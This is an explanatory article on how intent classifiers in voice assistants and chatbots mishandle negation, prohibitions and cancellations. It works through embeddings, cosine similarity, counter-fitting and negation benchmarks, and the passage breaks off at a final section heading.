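# Ambiguity and negation in intent classification: why a system may do the opposite of what it was told

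## How a system turns a command into an action

Intent classification is the step in which a computer system matches what a person says or types, called an utterance, to one of the actions it can carry out. The label the system gives the utterance, such as "raise temperature" or "play music", is the intent. Voice assistants, car dashboards, telephone menus and customer-service chatbots all depend on this step.

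This process usually works well. It works less well when a command contains a "not", leaves something out, hints at what the speaker wants, or means the opposite of its words. Many of the resulting errors are merely odd, but some are reversed actions, in which the system does the opposite of what the user asked, such as cooling the room when the user wants heat.

"Make it warmer" is a useful command to trace through a voice assistant because it is short, ordinary, and missing about half the information a thermostat needs.

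### From sound to device call

Speech recognition comes first and turns the sound into text. A mistake here affects every later step. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. In a test with background chatter, the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model then produced an instruction to deactivate an object named "feet". Some newer models skip the transcript and go straight from audio to the instruction. Even with a perfect transcript of "make it warmer", a system can still misinterpret the command in many ways.

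The system next picks the intent. Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a smart home, lists its intents in *Built-in intents*. They include HassTurnOn, HassTurnOff, HassSetVolume and HassNevermind, which does nothing and lets a user cancel a request. Several come in opposed pairs, such as the intents for adding time to a timer and removing it.

An action usually needs details as well, called slots, such as the device, room, direction or amount. *Converse* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a system for building chatbots, treats an intent as a task with a set of slots to fill. In the simplest case, the chatbot asks the user for the missing ones in turn. That is reasonable for booking a flight, but people would soon stop using a kitchen speaker that asked three questions before adjusting the thermostat, so home systems fill most of the gaps themselves.

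The last step is the device call, the message that makes the thermostat do something. Amazon's *Alexa.ThermostatController Interface 3.2*, the documentation for companies that connect thermostats to the voice assistant Alexa, lists "Alexa, make it warmer in here" among the things users might say. It doesn't specify which message follows, but the most likely one is AdjustTargetTemperature. This message identifies the device and includes a number, targetSetpointDelta, by which the thermostat should change its target temperature. The number can be positive or negative. In Amazon's example it is −2.0 degrees Celsius, and removing the minus sign would make the same message raise the target temperature instead of lowering it.

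For "make it warmer", then, the finished structure looks roughly like this:

| Part | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | adjust temperature | "make" and "warmer" |
| Device | living-room thermostat | not in the words; the system infers it |
| Direction | up | "warmer" |
| Amount | 2°F | not in the words; a default |

Even the first row is a guess, since "it" could refer to the bath water. The system must fill in the device row, because the action in Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature* requires a target, which can be a single thermostat, a room or a whole floor. Systems often use the microphone's location to choose the target. According to Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist*, when a user says "set brightness to 50%" without naming a room, the command applies to the area of the device that picked it up.

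If a command doesn't specify an amount, the manufacturer chooses one. The home-security company Alarm.com tells its customers, in *Control thermostats with the Smart Home skill for Amazon Alexa*, that commands such as "make the Living Room colder" change the temperature by 2 degrees Fahrenheit. Google's *Smart Home TemperatureSetting Trait Schema* defines finer gradations for thermostats that accept commands but cannot report their current settings. If the user names a number of degrees, the call contains that number. If the user says "a lot warmer" or "turn down a little", the call contains a whole-number weight. The sign again indicates the direction, so −5 means lowering the temperature a lot.

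Systems represent the direction of a change in different ways. Some make "raise temperature" and "lower temperature" two separate intents, as Home Assistant does with adding and removing timer minutes. Others use a single intent and record the direction in a slot or a sign. The same reversed action, such as cooling a room the user wanted warmer, is a wrong label in the first kind of system and a wrong slot value in the second.

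### Keyword and pattern rules

The oldest way to match words to an intent is to write rules by hand. The crudest kind of rule looks for a keyword, such as one that raises the temperature if the text contains "warmer". This rule works for "make it warmer" and "warmer please", but it also raises the temperature when the user says "don't make it warmer".

Pattern rules are stricter, because they describe the whole sentence. Home Assistant's *Recognizing intents from user input* gives this template:

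`(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights`

Round brackets hold alternatives, square brackets hold an optional word, and curly brackets mark a slot. The template matches "turn on kitchen lights" and "switch on the kitchen lights", and both fill the area slot with "kitchen". A template for the thermostat might read `make (it | the {area}) warmer`, which matches "make it warmer" but not "make it a bit warmer" until somebody adds "a bit" to the template. It also doesn't match "don't make it warmer" if the template has to cover the entire utterance.

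Assist, the voice assistant built into Home Assistant, worked this way from the start and still does in 2026. It can run without an internet connection on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Home Assistant warns users that a small change in wording can stop a sentence from matching. Assist then replies "Sorry, I couldn't understand that", which is irritating, but it leaves the thermostat setting unchanged.

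According to Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025), version 2025.9 added a "fuzzy matcher", at first only for English, that handles extra words and alternative phrasings better. The system should therefore fail to understand fewer commands. But the matcher also has to be designed more carefully, because it can safely ignore an extra word like "please", while ignoring "not" would reverse the command's meaning.

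### An encoder with a trained classifier

Instead of writing rules, a developer can collect example utterances, label each with its intent, and let a program find the connection. The program needs numbers to work with, and an encoder supplies them. An encoder is a model, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that turns an utterance into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, that represents it. Real embeddings commonly have several hundred numbers. Three are enough to show the mechanics, so suppose that an encoder produces these (the values are invented):

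- "make it warmer": (2, 1, 2)
- "turn up the heating": (2, 2, 1)
- "play some jazz": (1, 2, −2)

No single number need mean anything a person could name. What matters is how the lists compare with one another.

The classifier takes the embedding from the encoder and has a list of weights for each intent. To score an intent, it multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching weight and adds up the products. Suppose training has produced the weights (1, 0, 1) for "raise temperature" and (0, 1, −1) for "play music". "Make it warmer" then scores 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 for the first intent and 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 for the second. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. In this example, "raise temperature" gets a probability of a little over 99%. The system picks the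 intent with the highest probability or, if no probability is high enough, declines to act or asks the user.

The program finds its weights through training. It starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares its output with the correct labels and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Another component fills the slots, often by labeling individual words, so that "kitchen" in "make the kitchen warmer" is identified as the room.

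Before large language models, this was a standard design for commercial assistants and chatbots, and it is still used where speed and cost matter. One drawback is that most systems of this type need new labelled data and retraining for each new task, as Xie and colleagues point out.

### An encoder and the nearest intent

A system can keep the encoder and drop the trained classifier. The developer stores a few example sentences for each intent, along with their embeddings. The system computes the embedding of each new utterance, finds the stored example with the closest embedding, and uses that example's intent.

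"Closest" usually means highest cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Each of the three invented vectors has length 3, because its squared numbers add up to 9. For "make it warmer" and "turn up the heating", the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 3 × 3 = 9, gives a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89. For "make it warmer" and "play some jazz", the products add up to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. If "turn up the heating" is the stored example for "raise temperature", the system raises the temperature.

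Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a value of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions. The sentences they represent need not have opposite meanings, and the formula doesn't ensure that "make it warmer" and "make it cooler" will score anywhere near −1. The formula also weights every number in the embedding equally, whereas a trained classifier can put a large weight on the numbers that separate heating from cooling.

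Nearest-intent matching is convenient because developers can add an intent by adding a few sentences. *Converse* offers the same convenience, but it uses a model to judge whether the new utterance and a stored sample mean the same thing, rather than measuring vector distance. In 2026 developers use nearest-intent matching mostly for chatbots whose list of intents keeps changing, and as a low-compute first stage that identifies which requests need a larger model.

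### A generative model that writes the call

A generative model is a language model that writes out the action or answer as text, one word or piece of a word at a time. The developer gives it a prompt containing the utterance, the functions it may call and, usually, the devices in the home. For "make it warmer" it might write:

`adjust_temperature(device="living_room", change=2)`

The system outputs the intent, device, direction and amount in one line, and ordinary software then sends the call to the thermostat. Choi and colleagues use a commercial example of this kind, where every command corresponds to one of 42 functions. The correct output for "Turn off the screen brightness" is `set_brightness(brightness=0)`.

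The big home assistants have moved to this design. Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, Amazon's rebuilt Alexa, described the sequence in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The language model first chooses an "expert", a piece of software for one kind of job, such as reminders. It then chooses one of the expert's functions, and then the values to give that function. Including a list of the household's lights in the prompt helps with "turn on the lights", but Tran's team found that the same list made the model worse at handling requests for music.

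Google is similarly replacing Google Assistant on its home speakers with Gemini for Home. A household that switches cannot switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Early complaints were largely about speed, and Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google finished rolling out faster responses to common smart-home commands in November 2026.

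Unlike a list of templates, a generative model can write a call to a device that does not exist, or write different calls for the same command on different days. When Amazon announced Alexa+, it conceded that large language models often give different answers to the same question, which may be tolerable in a chat but not when the answer controls something in the home.

### Assistants that combine designs

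Partly for that reason, few large assistants rely on a single design. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a system that tries templates first on every command and passes only what they cannot parse to a language model, if the user has set one up. The templates handle "Turn on the kitchen light", while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes to the model. This is fast and takes little computing power, but the model never receives a command that a template has matched wrongly, so it cannot correct the mistake.

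Alexa+ uses several language models along with many smaller models trained for single jobs. Tran considered a language model overkill for "Alexa, stop". The talk does not specify how many of the smaller models classify intents. In one arrangement it describes, a fast model makes a first guess and the system starts to act on it while a larger, more careful model works on the same request. If the two disagree, the system discards the first guess and follows the larger model. Tran said the early action must be harmless or easy to undo.

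### Shortcuts, and what accuracy hides

The keyword rule for "warmer" is a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives the right answer on most examples without using the meaning. Anyone can see the shortcut in a hand-written rule, but a trained model can learn the same one without anyone noticing. If nearly every training utterance containing "warmer" is labeled "raise temperature", the model can do well in training just by linking that word to that label. It will also do well on a test made of similar sentences, and the standard command datasets consist largely of plain requests.

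The usual test score, accuracy, adds to the problem because it counts every error equally. It is the share of utterances to which the system assigns the correct intent. In a test of 1,000 commands, 40 might ask for a warmer or cooler room. If one system gets all 40 right but makes 30 mistakes elsewhere, such as playing a jazz radio station instead of a jazz playlist, and another reverses 30 of the 40 but makes no other mistakes, both have an accuracy of 97%. Exact match, the stricter measure that Choi and colleagues apply to device calls, also requires every slot to be right, but it still counts a wrong direction and a wrong radio station as one error each.

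The two are hardly equivalent for the person in the room. Someone who wants the thermostat 2 degrees higher and gets no response is 2 degrees short. If the system lowers the setting by 2 degrees instead, the shortfall is 4, and repeating the command makes it 6. Heating is slow, so the person may take half an hour to notice. To catch this, a developer has to count reversed actions separately, as a share of the commands that have a direction. By that measure, the first system's error rate is zero and the second's is 75%.

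## What negation does to a command

Suppose an assistant mishears something on the television and raises a thermostat from 18°C to 21°C. If the user then says "make it cooler", that is the opposite command, and a system with a default step of 1 degree should lower the target to 20°C. If the user says "don't make it warmer", that is a prohibition, which rules out raising the target but asks for no other change, so the target should stay at 21°C. If the user says "no, I didn't ask for heat", that is most likely a cancellation, a request to undo the change, so the target should go back to 18°C.

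People easily confuse a prohibition with the opposite command. Suppose a thermostat is set to 21 and a user says "don't turn it up." If the system ignores the "don't" and goes up to 22, the mistake is obvious. If it interprets the command as "turn it down" and goes to 20, it has also failed, because the user may have been comfortable at 21 and only wanted to overrule someone else in the room. This second mistake is harder to catch because the system seems to have noticed the negation. A developer who counts only reversed actions will also miss it, since it isn't strictly a reversal.

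Obeying a prohibition can require a system to act. If the heating schedule will raise the target temperature at six and the user says "don't make it warmer" at half past five, the system should delay the increase. It is unclear how long the delay should last, but a reasonable guess is the rest of the evening, not the rest of the winter.

When a system obeys a prohibition, there is also nothing for the user to observe. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *“Not” in the brain and behavior*, describe a child who holds a finger just short of a sibling's arm and protests, "I'm not touching them." An observer sees only a finger near an arm. Likewise, a user who sees the thermostat stay at 21 can't tell whether the system understood the command or the microphone was off. A short reply such as "OK, leaving it at 21" confirms that the system understood.

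To carry out a cancellation, a system must remember the previous setting, because "lower the temperature" and "put it back" can lead to different temperatures. Users also word cancellations in many ways. *Negation in User Messages*, a forum post from Rasa, a chatbot framework, gives the example of a bot that asks a user for final confirmation of a bank transfer. The user might reply "I don't want to transfer the funds", or ask the bot to cancel or abort the transfer. Only the first reply contains a negation word, so a program that searches for such words would miss the other two.

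### Cue and scope

Researchers call the word or phrase that negates the cue, and the part of the utterance it applies to the scope. Cues include "not", "don't", "never" and "except". In "don't make it warmer, just turn on the fan", the cue is "don't" and its scope is "make it warmer". "Turn on the fan" is outside the scope, and a system that treats the rest of the sentence as part of the scope will leave the fan off.

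Early work on finding negation scopes automatically used medical reports and biology papers, according to the history in *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), which deals with customer-service conversations. In 2009 Morante and Daelemans used one model to find the negation cues and a combination of models to mark the scope of each. For a shared task in 2012, the organisers released Conan Doyle stories with the cues and scopes marked. Medical reports and Conan Doyle stories offer little practice with commands to devices such as thermostats. In conversation, a program also often needs the previous utterances to interpret a negation, as *Towards detecting intra- and inter-sentential negation scope and focus in dialogue* points out. When a user just says "no", the whole scope is in an earlier turn.

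Finding the scope still doesn't settle what to do, as these cases show:

| Utterance | Cue | Scope | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's not warm enough" | not | warm enough | raise the temperature |
| "Don't let it get cold" | don't | let it get cold | keep the temperature above some minimum |
| "Turn off all the lights except the bedroom" | except | the bedroom | turn off the others, leave the bedroom alone |
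| "Don't turn off the heating until ten" | don't | turn off the heating, before ten | keep the heating on until ten |
| "I don't want no heating" | don't, no | depends on the dialect | ask |
| "I don't think it should be warmer" | don't | it should be warmer | make no change |

In "It's not warm enough", the "not" negates a description of the room, and the speaker implies a request by complaining. The right action is the same as for "make it warmer". A system that ignores any request containing "not" does nothing, and one that reverses the direction cools a room that is already too cold.

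The only temperature word in "don't let it get cold" is "cold". The user wants a lower limit on the temperature but hasn't said what it should be. If the room is at 21°C, nothing needs to change yet. Turning the heating up a little would be a forgivable misreading, but cooling the room would cause what the user wanted to prevent.

In "turn off all the lights except the bedroom", "except" negates part of a slot and leaves the action unchanged. The system has to take the list of all the lights and subtract one room. A program that only picks out room names will find "bedroom" and may turn off that light alone, which gets every room wrong. Developers can't count on their tools to prevent this. In the Rasa forum thread *Default Negation Detection*, someone asked whether the software handles negated slot values and was told that it doesn't and that developers have to write their own logic. A hobbyist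 on the site of the home-automation tool Node-RED shared a set-up with a separate intent called "turnalloffexcept". That works for turning things off, but dimming everything except the bedroom would need another intent.

With "until ten", the prohibition ends at ten. Most listeners would assume that the heating may go off then, and perhaps that it should, though neither is strictly stated. A system that picks up "turn off", "heating" and "ten" might schedule a switch-off for ten. The error goes unnoticed unless the regular schedule already turns the heating off at nine. In that case nothing blocks the earlier switch-off, and the heating goes off an hour too soon.

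"I don't want no heating" is a double negative. Logically, the two negatives cancel out, and the speaker wants some heating. In many dialects of English, the "no" reinforces the "don't", and the speaker wants none. Stress often makes the meaning clear in speech, since someone who strongly stresses the "no" probably means the logical version, but an ordinary transcript doesn't record stress. It is better to ask than to guess here, because a system that guesses wrong will do the opposite of what the speaker wanted.

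In "I don't think it should be warmer", the "don't" is attached to "think", so the sentence literally means only that the speaker lacks an opinion. Listeners usually understand it as "I think it shouldn't be warmer". Linguists call this negative raising, as if the "not" had moved up from the inner clause. A program that applies the "don't" only to "think" reads the rest as "it should be warmer" and turns up the heat. "Want" and "believe" work the same way as "think", but "I didn't say it should be warmer" leaves open what the speaker wants. If the assistant has just turned up the heating, that sentence is a request to cancel the change.

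### How people read "not hot"

People don't read "not hot" as "cold", so a programmer who takes the shortcut of replacing "not" plus an adjective with the antonym changes the meaning of the phrase.

In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 people read short phrases such as "really not hot" one word at a time and rated each phrase from 1 to 10 on a scale between two antonyms, such as cold and hot. Across six pairs of adjectives, "not" moved the rating towards the antonym, but never as far as the antonym itself. "Not hot", for example, was rated nearer the middle of the scale than "cold". Ratings also varied more for negated phrases than for phrases without "not".

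The cursor's path shows when the "not" took effect. From about 450 to 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, the cursor drifted towards the adjective's own side, as if the "not" were absent. It moved towards the other side only from about 700 milliseconds. Participants got feedback on their answers, which could have taught them where the researchers thought "not hot" belonged, so the team repeated the experiment with 55 new people and no feedback. They found the same pattern, but the turn came later, at about 910 milliseconds. Results for phrases with "not not" differed in this second round, and the researchers left them out of the timing analysis.

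A further experiment recorded the magnetic fields of 26 people's brains as they read similar phrases, with "cool" and "warm" as the temperature words. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the high adjectives (warm, loud) from the low ones (cool, quiet) in phrases without "not", and it still did better than chance on phrases with "not". The brain signals for "not warm" therefore resembled those for "warm" more than those for "cool", although they were weaker than for plain "warm". This result covers roughly the first half second after the adjective, before the cursor turned around, so it doesn't rule out a bigger change later.

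The study tested bare phrases rather than commands, and Zuanazzi and colleagues note that context can affect how people understand a negation. But the results do count against replacing a negated adjective with its antonym. Someone who asks for a bath that is "not hot" probably wants it lukewarm, and a system that makes the swap will run it cold. The swap is worse for a prohibition, because someone who says "don't make it warmer" is not asking for any change in temperature.

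### Intent lists with no place for "don't"

A system could identify every negation cue and its scope correctly and still have no way to express the result, because a classifier can only choose from its list of intents. Most intents on these lists are things to do. Hugging Face's *smart lights en close field*, a collection of spoken lighting commands from the voice-assistant company Snips, has six intents, all of them changes: increase, decrease or set the brightness, set the colour, switch on, and switch off. The tutorial for Snips NLU, the company's software for understanding commands, builds a small home assistant with three intents: turn lights on, turn lights off, and set a room's temperature.

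A longer list of intents doesn't necessarily help. The *nlu evaluation data* dataset, in the catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, has 68 intents. Two of them, "general_negate" and "general_commandstop", sound like labels for a simple "no" and "stop". None of the labels for lights, smart plugs or volume means "leave it as it is". Home Assistant's do-nothing intent, HassNevermind, comes closer, but it has no slot for what the system should not do.

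A classifier with no intent for "don't make it warmer" has to match the command against intents that don't fit. "Raise temperature" is likely to get most of the probability, because encoders tend to give a sentence and its negation similar embeddings. If no intent scores high enough, the system does nothing, which happens to be what the user wanted.

The people who label training data have to work with the same lists, and many negated sentences do carry a positive intent. MASSIVE, a dataset of voice-assistant commands that developers use to train and test classifiers, has 60 intents. One training set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, appears to derive from MASSIVE and includes "don't talk" as an example of muting the volume. Another training set on the site includes "i don't need the shopping list delete it" as an example of removing a list.

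"I don't need light" is less clear-cut. A similar dataset on Hugging Face pairs it with several candidate intents and marks "iot hue lightoff", the intent for turning lights off, as correct. That makes sense if a light is on and the user is leaving the room. But if the assistant has just offered to switch on a second lamp, the user is refusing the offer, and turning the lights off would take away the lamp they were reading by.

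A model could learn from examples like these that "don't" plus the name of a thing means "switch the thing off". This rule gives the right answer for talking, lists and lights, but the wrong one for "don't make it warmer". Negated commands are rare in training data, so few other examples would correct the mistake. Some labels are also wrong. In a copy of MASSIVE on Hugging Face, the utterance "lights out" has the label for turning the lights on, "iot_hue_lighton". One bad row will hardly affect a trained model, but a nearest-intent system that stored it as an example would turn the lights on for anyone who said "lights out".

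The simplest fix is to add a "no change" intent. It is probably better to keep the usual intents and add a slot that records whether the user wants the action or forbids it. "Don't turn off the heating until ten" then becomes "turn off heating, forbidden, until ten", so the system can block a shutdown scheduled for nine.

### How Converse handles negation

*Converse*, a chatbot system from Salesforce, adds a separate check for negation without changing the intent model. Its developers, Xie and colleagues, chose this approach because they consider it fairly common for a system to treat "X does Y" and "X does not Y" as nearly the same, and because they find it much easier to work out what a user wants than what a user doesn't want.

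The procedure, which Lin, in *Converse Task-Oriented Dialogue System Simplifies Chatbot Building, Handles Complex Tasks*, sets out for developers, works like this for "I don't want to check my order status":

1. The intent model scores how strongly the utterance implies each stored sample sentence, of which there are three to five per task. The best match wins if its score passes a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Here the winner is "check order", because the model has overlooked the "don't".
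2. A negation detector, made of hand-written rules, looks for a cue and then for its scope. It finds "don't" and "want to check my order status".
3. A last set of rules combines the two results. The detector has found a negation and the intent model has read the sentence as if there were none, so the system replaces "check order" with None.

The third step requires knowing that the intent model's prediction didn't account for the negation. For "don't talk", the model might predict "mute" because of the "don't", and None would then replace a correct answer. Salesforce's *Intent resolution for chatbot conversations with negation and coreferences* (2022), a patent application from several of the same developers, describes a system that checks for this by scoring the sentence with and without the negation, then using both scores to decide.

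Some invented scores show how this could work. Suppose "I don't want to check my order status" scores 0.85 for "check order", and "I want to check my order status" scores 0.95. Removing the negation made little difference, so the model probably failed to account for it, and the system should output None. If "don't talk" scores 0.9 for "mute" and "talk" scores 0.1 for the same intent, the negation made a large difference, and the system should keep "mute". It should likewise keep "raise temperature" for "it's not warm enough", provided that "it's warm enough" scores low for that intent. If the model relies mainly on the word "warm", both versions score high and the system wrongly outputs None.

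When the check goes wrong, the system usually does nothing, which is better than doing the opposite of what it was told. This is the main attraction of the design. A team can also add the check to an existing system without retraining the intent model.

But None doesn't record what the user ruled out. It works for "don't make it warmer" if nothing else is about to change the temperature. After "don't turn off the heating until ten", however, a switch-off scheduled for nine still goes ahead. If the detector counts "except" as a negation cue, "turn off all the lights except the bedroom" also returns None, and every light stays on.

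Cancellations are a known gap in intent classification. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a user asks for an order status, and the bot requests an email address to verify their identity. The user replies, "I don't want to check order status anymore." The bot apologises for not recognising the email address and asks for a zip code. Detecting the negation would not be enough, because labelling the message None starts no new task but doesn't stop the one already running. If a thermostat with the same design had been set to 21 by mistake, it would stay there after the user said "no, I didn't ask for heat", even though the user wanted it back at 18.

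## Why opposite commands get similar vectors

When *Converse* matched "I don't want to check my order status" to "check order", its intent model had in effect skipped the "don't". Encoders similarly tend to place the embeddings of "make it warmer", "make it cooler" and "don't make it warmer" close together, so a system that picks the nearest intent can easily pick the wrong one. The reasons differ somewhat between opposite words and negated sentences. Researchers noticed the problem with opposite words first.

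### Words that share contexts

A program can learn word vectors from ordinary text, without a dictionary. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This works well for "sofa" and "couch", but opposites also occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word. Similarly, either "warmer" or "cooler" can follow "make it" or "two degrees".

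Some invented counts show the effect. Suppose a program counts how often three words occur near four others:

| | degrees | weather | blanket | ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warmer | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| cooler | 20 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| toastier | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity of "warmer" and "cooler" is 508/517, or about 0.98. For "warmer" and "toastier", which mean nearly the same thing, it is only about 0.73, because people rarely call the weather toastier. The last two columns help distinguish "warmer" from "cooler", but the numbers in the first two are so large that this difference has little effect on the similarity.

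### Counter-fitting

GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, gives some opposites similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the five words nearest to "expensive" in GloVe include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and that the nearest word to "east" is "west".

The team worked on dialogue state tracking, which means keeping a record of what a user wants, such as a cheap or expensive restaurant. Their tracker recognised only the exact words on its list of slot values, so they gave it a dictionary of rephrasings. To build the entry for "expensive", a program collected every word whose vector was within a certain distance of the vector for "expensive". If the entry included "cheaper", someone who asked for a cheaper restaurant could get an expensive one.

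Counter-fitting repairs word vectors after training. It needs a list of known antonyms and a list of known synonyms, and it measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine similarity. It then adds up three kinds of cost:

| Term | Applies to | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym repel | each listed pair of antonyms | 1 − d, or 0 if d is above 1 |
| Synonym attract | each listed pair of synonyms | d |
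| Vector space preservation | words that began within 0.2 of each other | any increase in d |

Suppose "warmer" and "cooler" start with a similarity of 0.7, so their distance is 0.3. The first term gives a penalty of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the program moves the vectors until their similarity is 0.2, the distance is 0.8 and the penalty falls to 0.2. At a similarity of 0 the penalty is zero, so the method pushes antonyms apart only until they are at right angles, not until they point in opposite directions.

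Moving "warmer" can also separate it from words that belong nearby. If its distance from "temperature" grows from 0.15 to 0.25, the third term penalizes the extra 0.1. The program gives the three terms equal weight and makes 20 passes over the data, adjusting the vectors to lower the total. This took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

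Counter-fitting improved the tracker modestly. On restaurant conversations, the tracker scored 68.6 without a dictionary, 72.5 with one built from the original GloVe vectors, and 73.4 with one built from the counter-fitted vectors. On tourist information, the scores were 60.5, 60.9 and 62.8. The gain may be small partly because the researchers tuned the dictionary's distance limit separately for each set of vectors, and a tighter limit already keeps some antonyms out. The scores also don't measure how many of the remaining errors swapped cheap for expensive.

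Counter-fitting also depends heavily on its lists. Mrkšić and colleagues looked at 17 word pairs that another set of vectors had badly misjudged, and counter-fitting corrected eight. Five of those eight were on neither list, but they were pairs such as "polite" and "proper", not opposites. The opposites it corrected, such as "south" and "north", were all listed. A developer who lists "hotter" and "colder" as opposites probably can't count on the method to separate "warmer" from "cooler" as well.

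### Antonyms in newer encoders

Counter-fitting gives each word one fixed vector. A modern sentence encoder processes all the words together, and its training often includes pairs of sentences that people have marked as similar or different. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this helps only a little.

In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared the embeddings of a large collection of English antonym and synonym pairs in several models, from GloVe to two recent OpenAI models. The similarity scores of the antonym pairs covered much the same range as those of the synonym pairs. A developer can therefore infer very little from a score of, say, 0.6 about whether two words are antonyms or synonyms.

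Raising the required similarity doesn't solve this either. When Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues grouped 15 million Turkish terms by meaning in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), opposites got into the groups of synonyms even with a high cut-off. The team eventually trained a separate classifier to sort pairs into synonyms, antonyms and words that merely belong to the same category, such as "cat" and "dog".

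These are results for words and short terms. For whole sentences, the best comparison is in Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. The researchers had a language model write sentences around 1,200 chosen words, along with altered versions of each sentence. They then measured the angle between the embeddings of the original and the altered sentence. A small angle means high similarity: 27 degrees, for example, corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89. These are the average angles for three of the seven models they tested:

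| Change to the sentence | SBERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18° | 9° | 12° |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27° | 21° | 17° |
| A negation added | 38° | 27° | 22° |
| The whole sentence paraphrased | 43° | 26° | 27° |

SBERT and SimCSE are sentence encoders, while Llama 3 is a generative model from which the researchers extracted embeddings. In all seven models, an antonym changed the sentence's embedding more than a synonym did, so the embeddings reflect the difference. But a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, changed the embedding even more than an antonym. A negation also changed it less than a paraphrase did in every model except SimCSE, where the two changes were nearly equal.

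This is a problem for nearest-intent matching. Suppose a developer has stored "turn up the heating" under "raise temperature" and "make the bedroom cooler" under "lower temperature", and a user says "make the bedroom warmer". The first stored sentence paraphrases part of the request, while the second differs from the request by one antonym. If the encoder behaves like those in the table, the second is closer to the request and the system cools the bedroom. Also storing "make the bedroom warmer" would prevent this error, and storing opposite commands in matched pairs is probably a good rule.

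### The Intent Semantics Toolkit

*Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of negated commands. It introduces the Intent Semantics Toolkit, a set of tests for encoders that developers use to recognise intents. The toolkit checks whether an encoder places an utterance nearer to another request for the same thing or to the utterance's negation.

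The researchers took ordinary utterances from three public intent datasets and had language models write two new kinds of utterance. Negations were difficult to produce. When asked only to negate "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta", GPT-4 wrote "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which is still a question about carry-on rules. The team therefore wrote several negated intents, such as "no need to set alarm", by hand for each original intent. GPT-4 then edited each utterance to express one of them, using six human-written examples as a guide.

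To create indirect requests, GPT-3.5 generated ten situations in which a customer might have a given intent. GPT-4 then wrote three utterances for each situation that hinted at the intent without stating it. For instance, "I feel like dancing" hints that the speaker wants music.

Eight people checked a sample of 180 utterances, with three judgments on each. After the researchers removed incomplete cases, 59 originals, 59 indirect requests and 59 negations remained. The judges found that all the originals and 52 of the indirect requests expressed the intent they were supposed to express. They thought 9 of the negations, about 15%, still expressed the intent they were supposed to reject. The test data is therefore usable but somewhat noisy.

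Each test item is a triplet: an original utterance u, a positive p that has the same intent, and a negation n. The encoder passes if it puts u closer to p than to n. With D for the distance (1 − cosine similarity) and N for the number of triplets, the success rate is:

success rate = (1/N) × Σ [D(u, p) < D(u, n)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. For example, u could be "make it warmer", p could be "turn up the heating" and n could be "don't make it warmer". If the distance from u to p is 0.25 and the distance from u to n is 0.08, the encoder fails because the negation is closer. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

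| Encoder | Positive is another direct request | Positive is an indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 22.6% | 3.9% |
| IAE | 24.0% | 3.2% |
| Instructor-base | 19.1% | 2.0% |
| Instructor-large | 23.4% | 3.6% |

IAE is an encoder trained specifically for intents, and the two Instructor models accept a written instruction about what the embedding is for. Instructor-large did best across the toolkit, but it still put the negation closer than another direct request about three times out of four, and closer than an indirect request nearly every time.

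Faulty test items can't explain this. If 15% of the negations are faulty and all of them were wrongly counted as failures, Instructor-large's true score on direct requests would still be at most about 39%.

The toolkit also includes an ordinary classification test. For each intent, the system averages the embeddings of the intent's name and ten examples, then assigns a new utterance to the intent with the nearest average. Instructor-large got 86.2% of the original utterances right this way, but only 34.3% of the indirect requests. Some indirect requests have more than one reasonable answer. For example, "set the mood please" could be about lights or music. GPT-4 got 55.2% right when it chose from a short list that always included the right answer, so ambiguity probably accounts for much of the difficulty, though not all of it.

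### Retraining an encoder on negations

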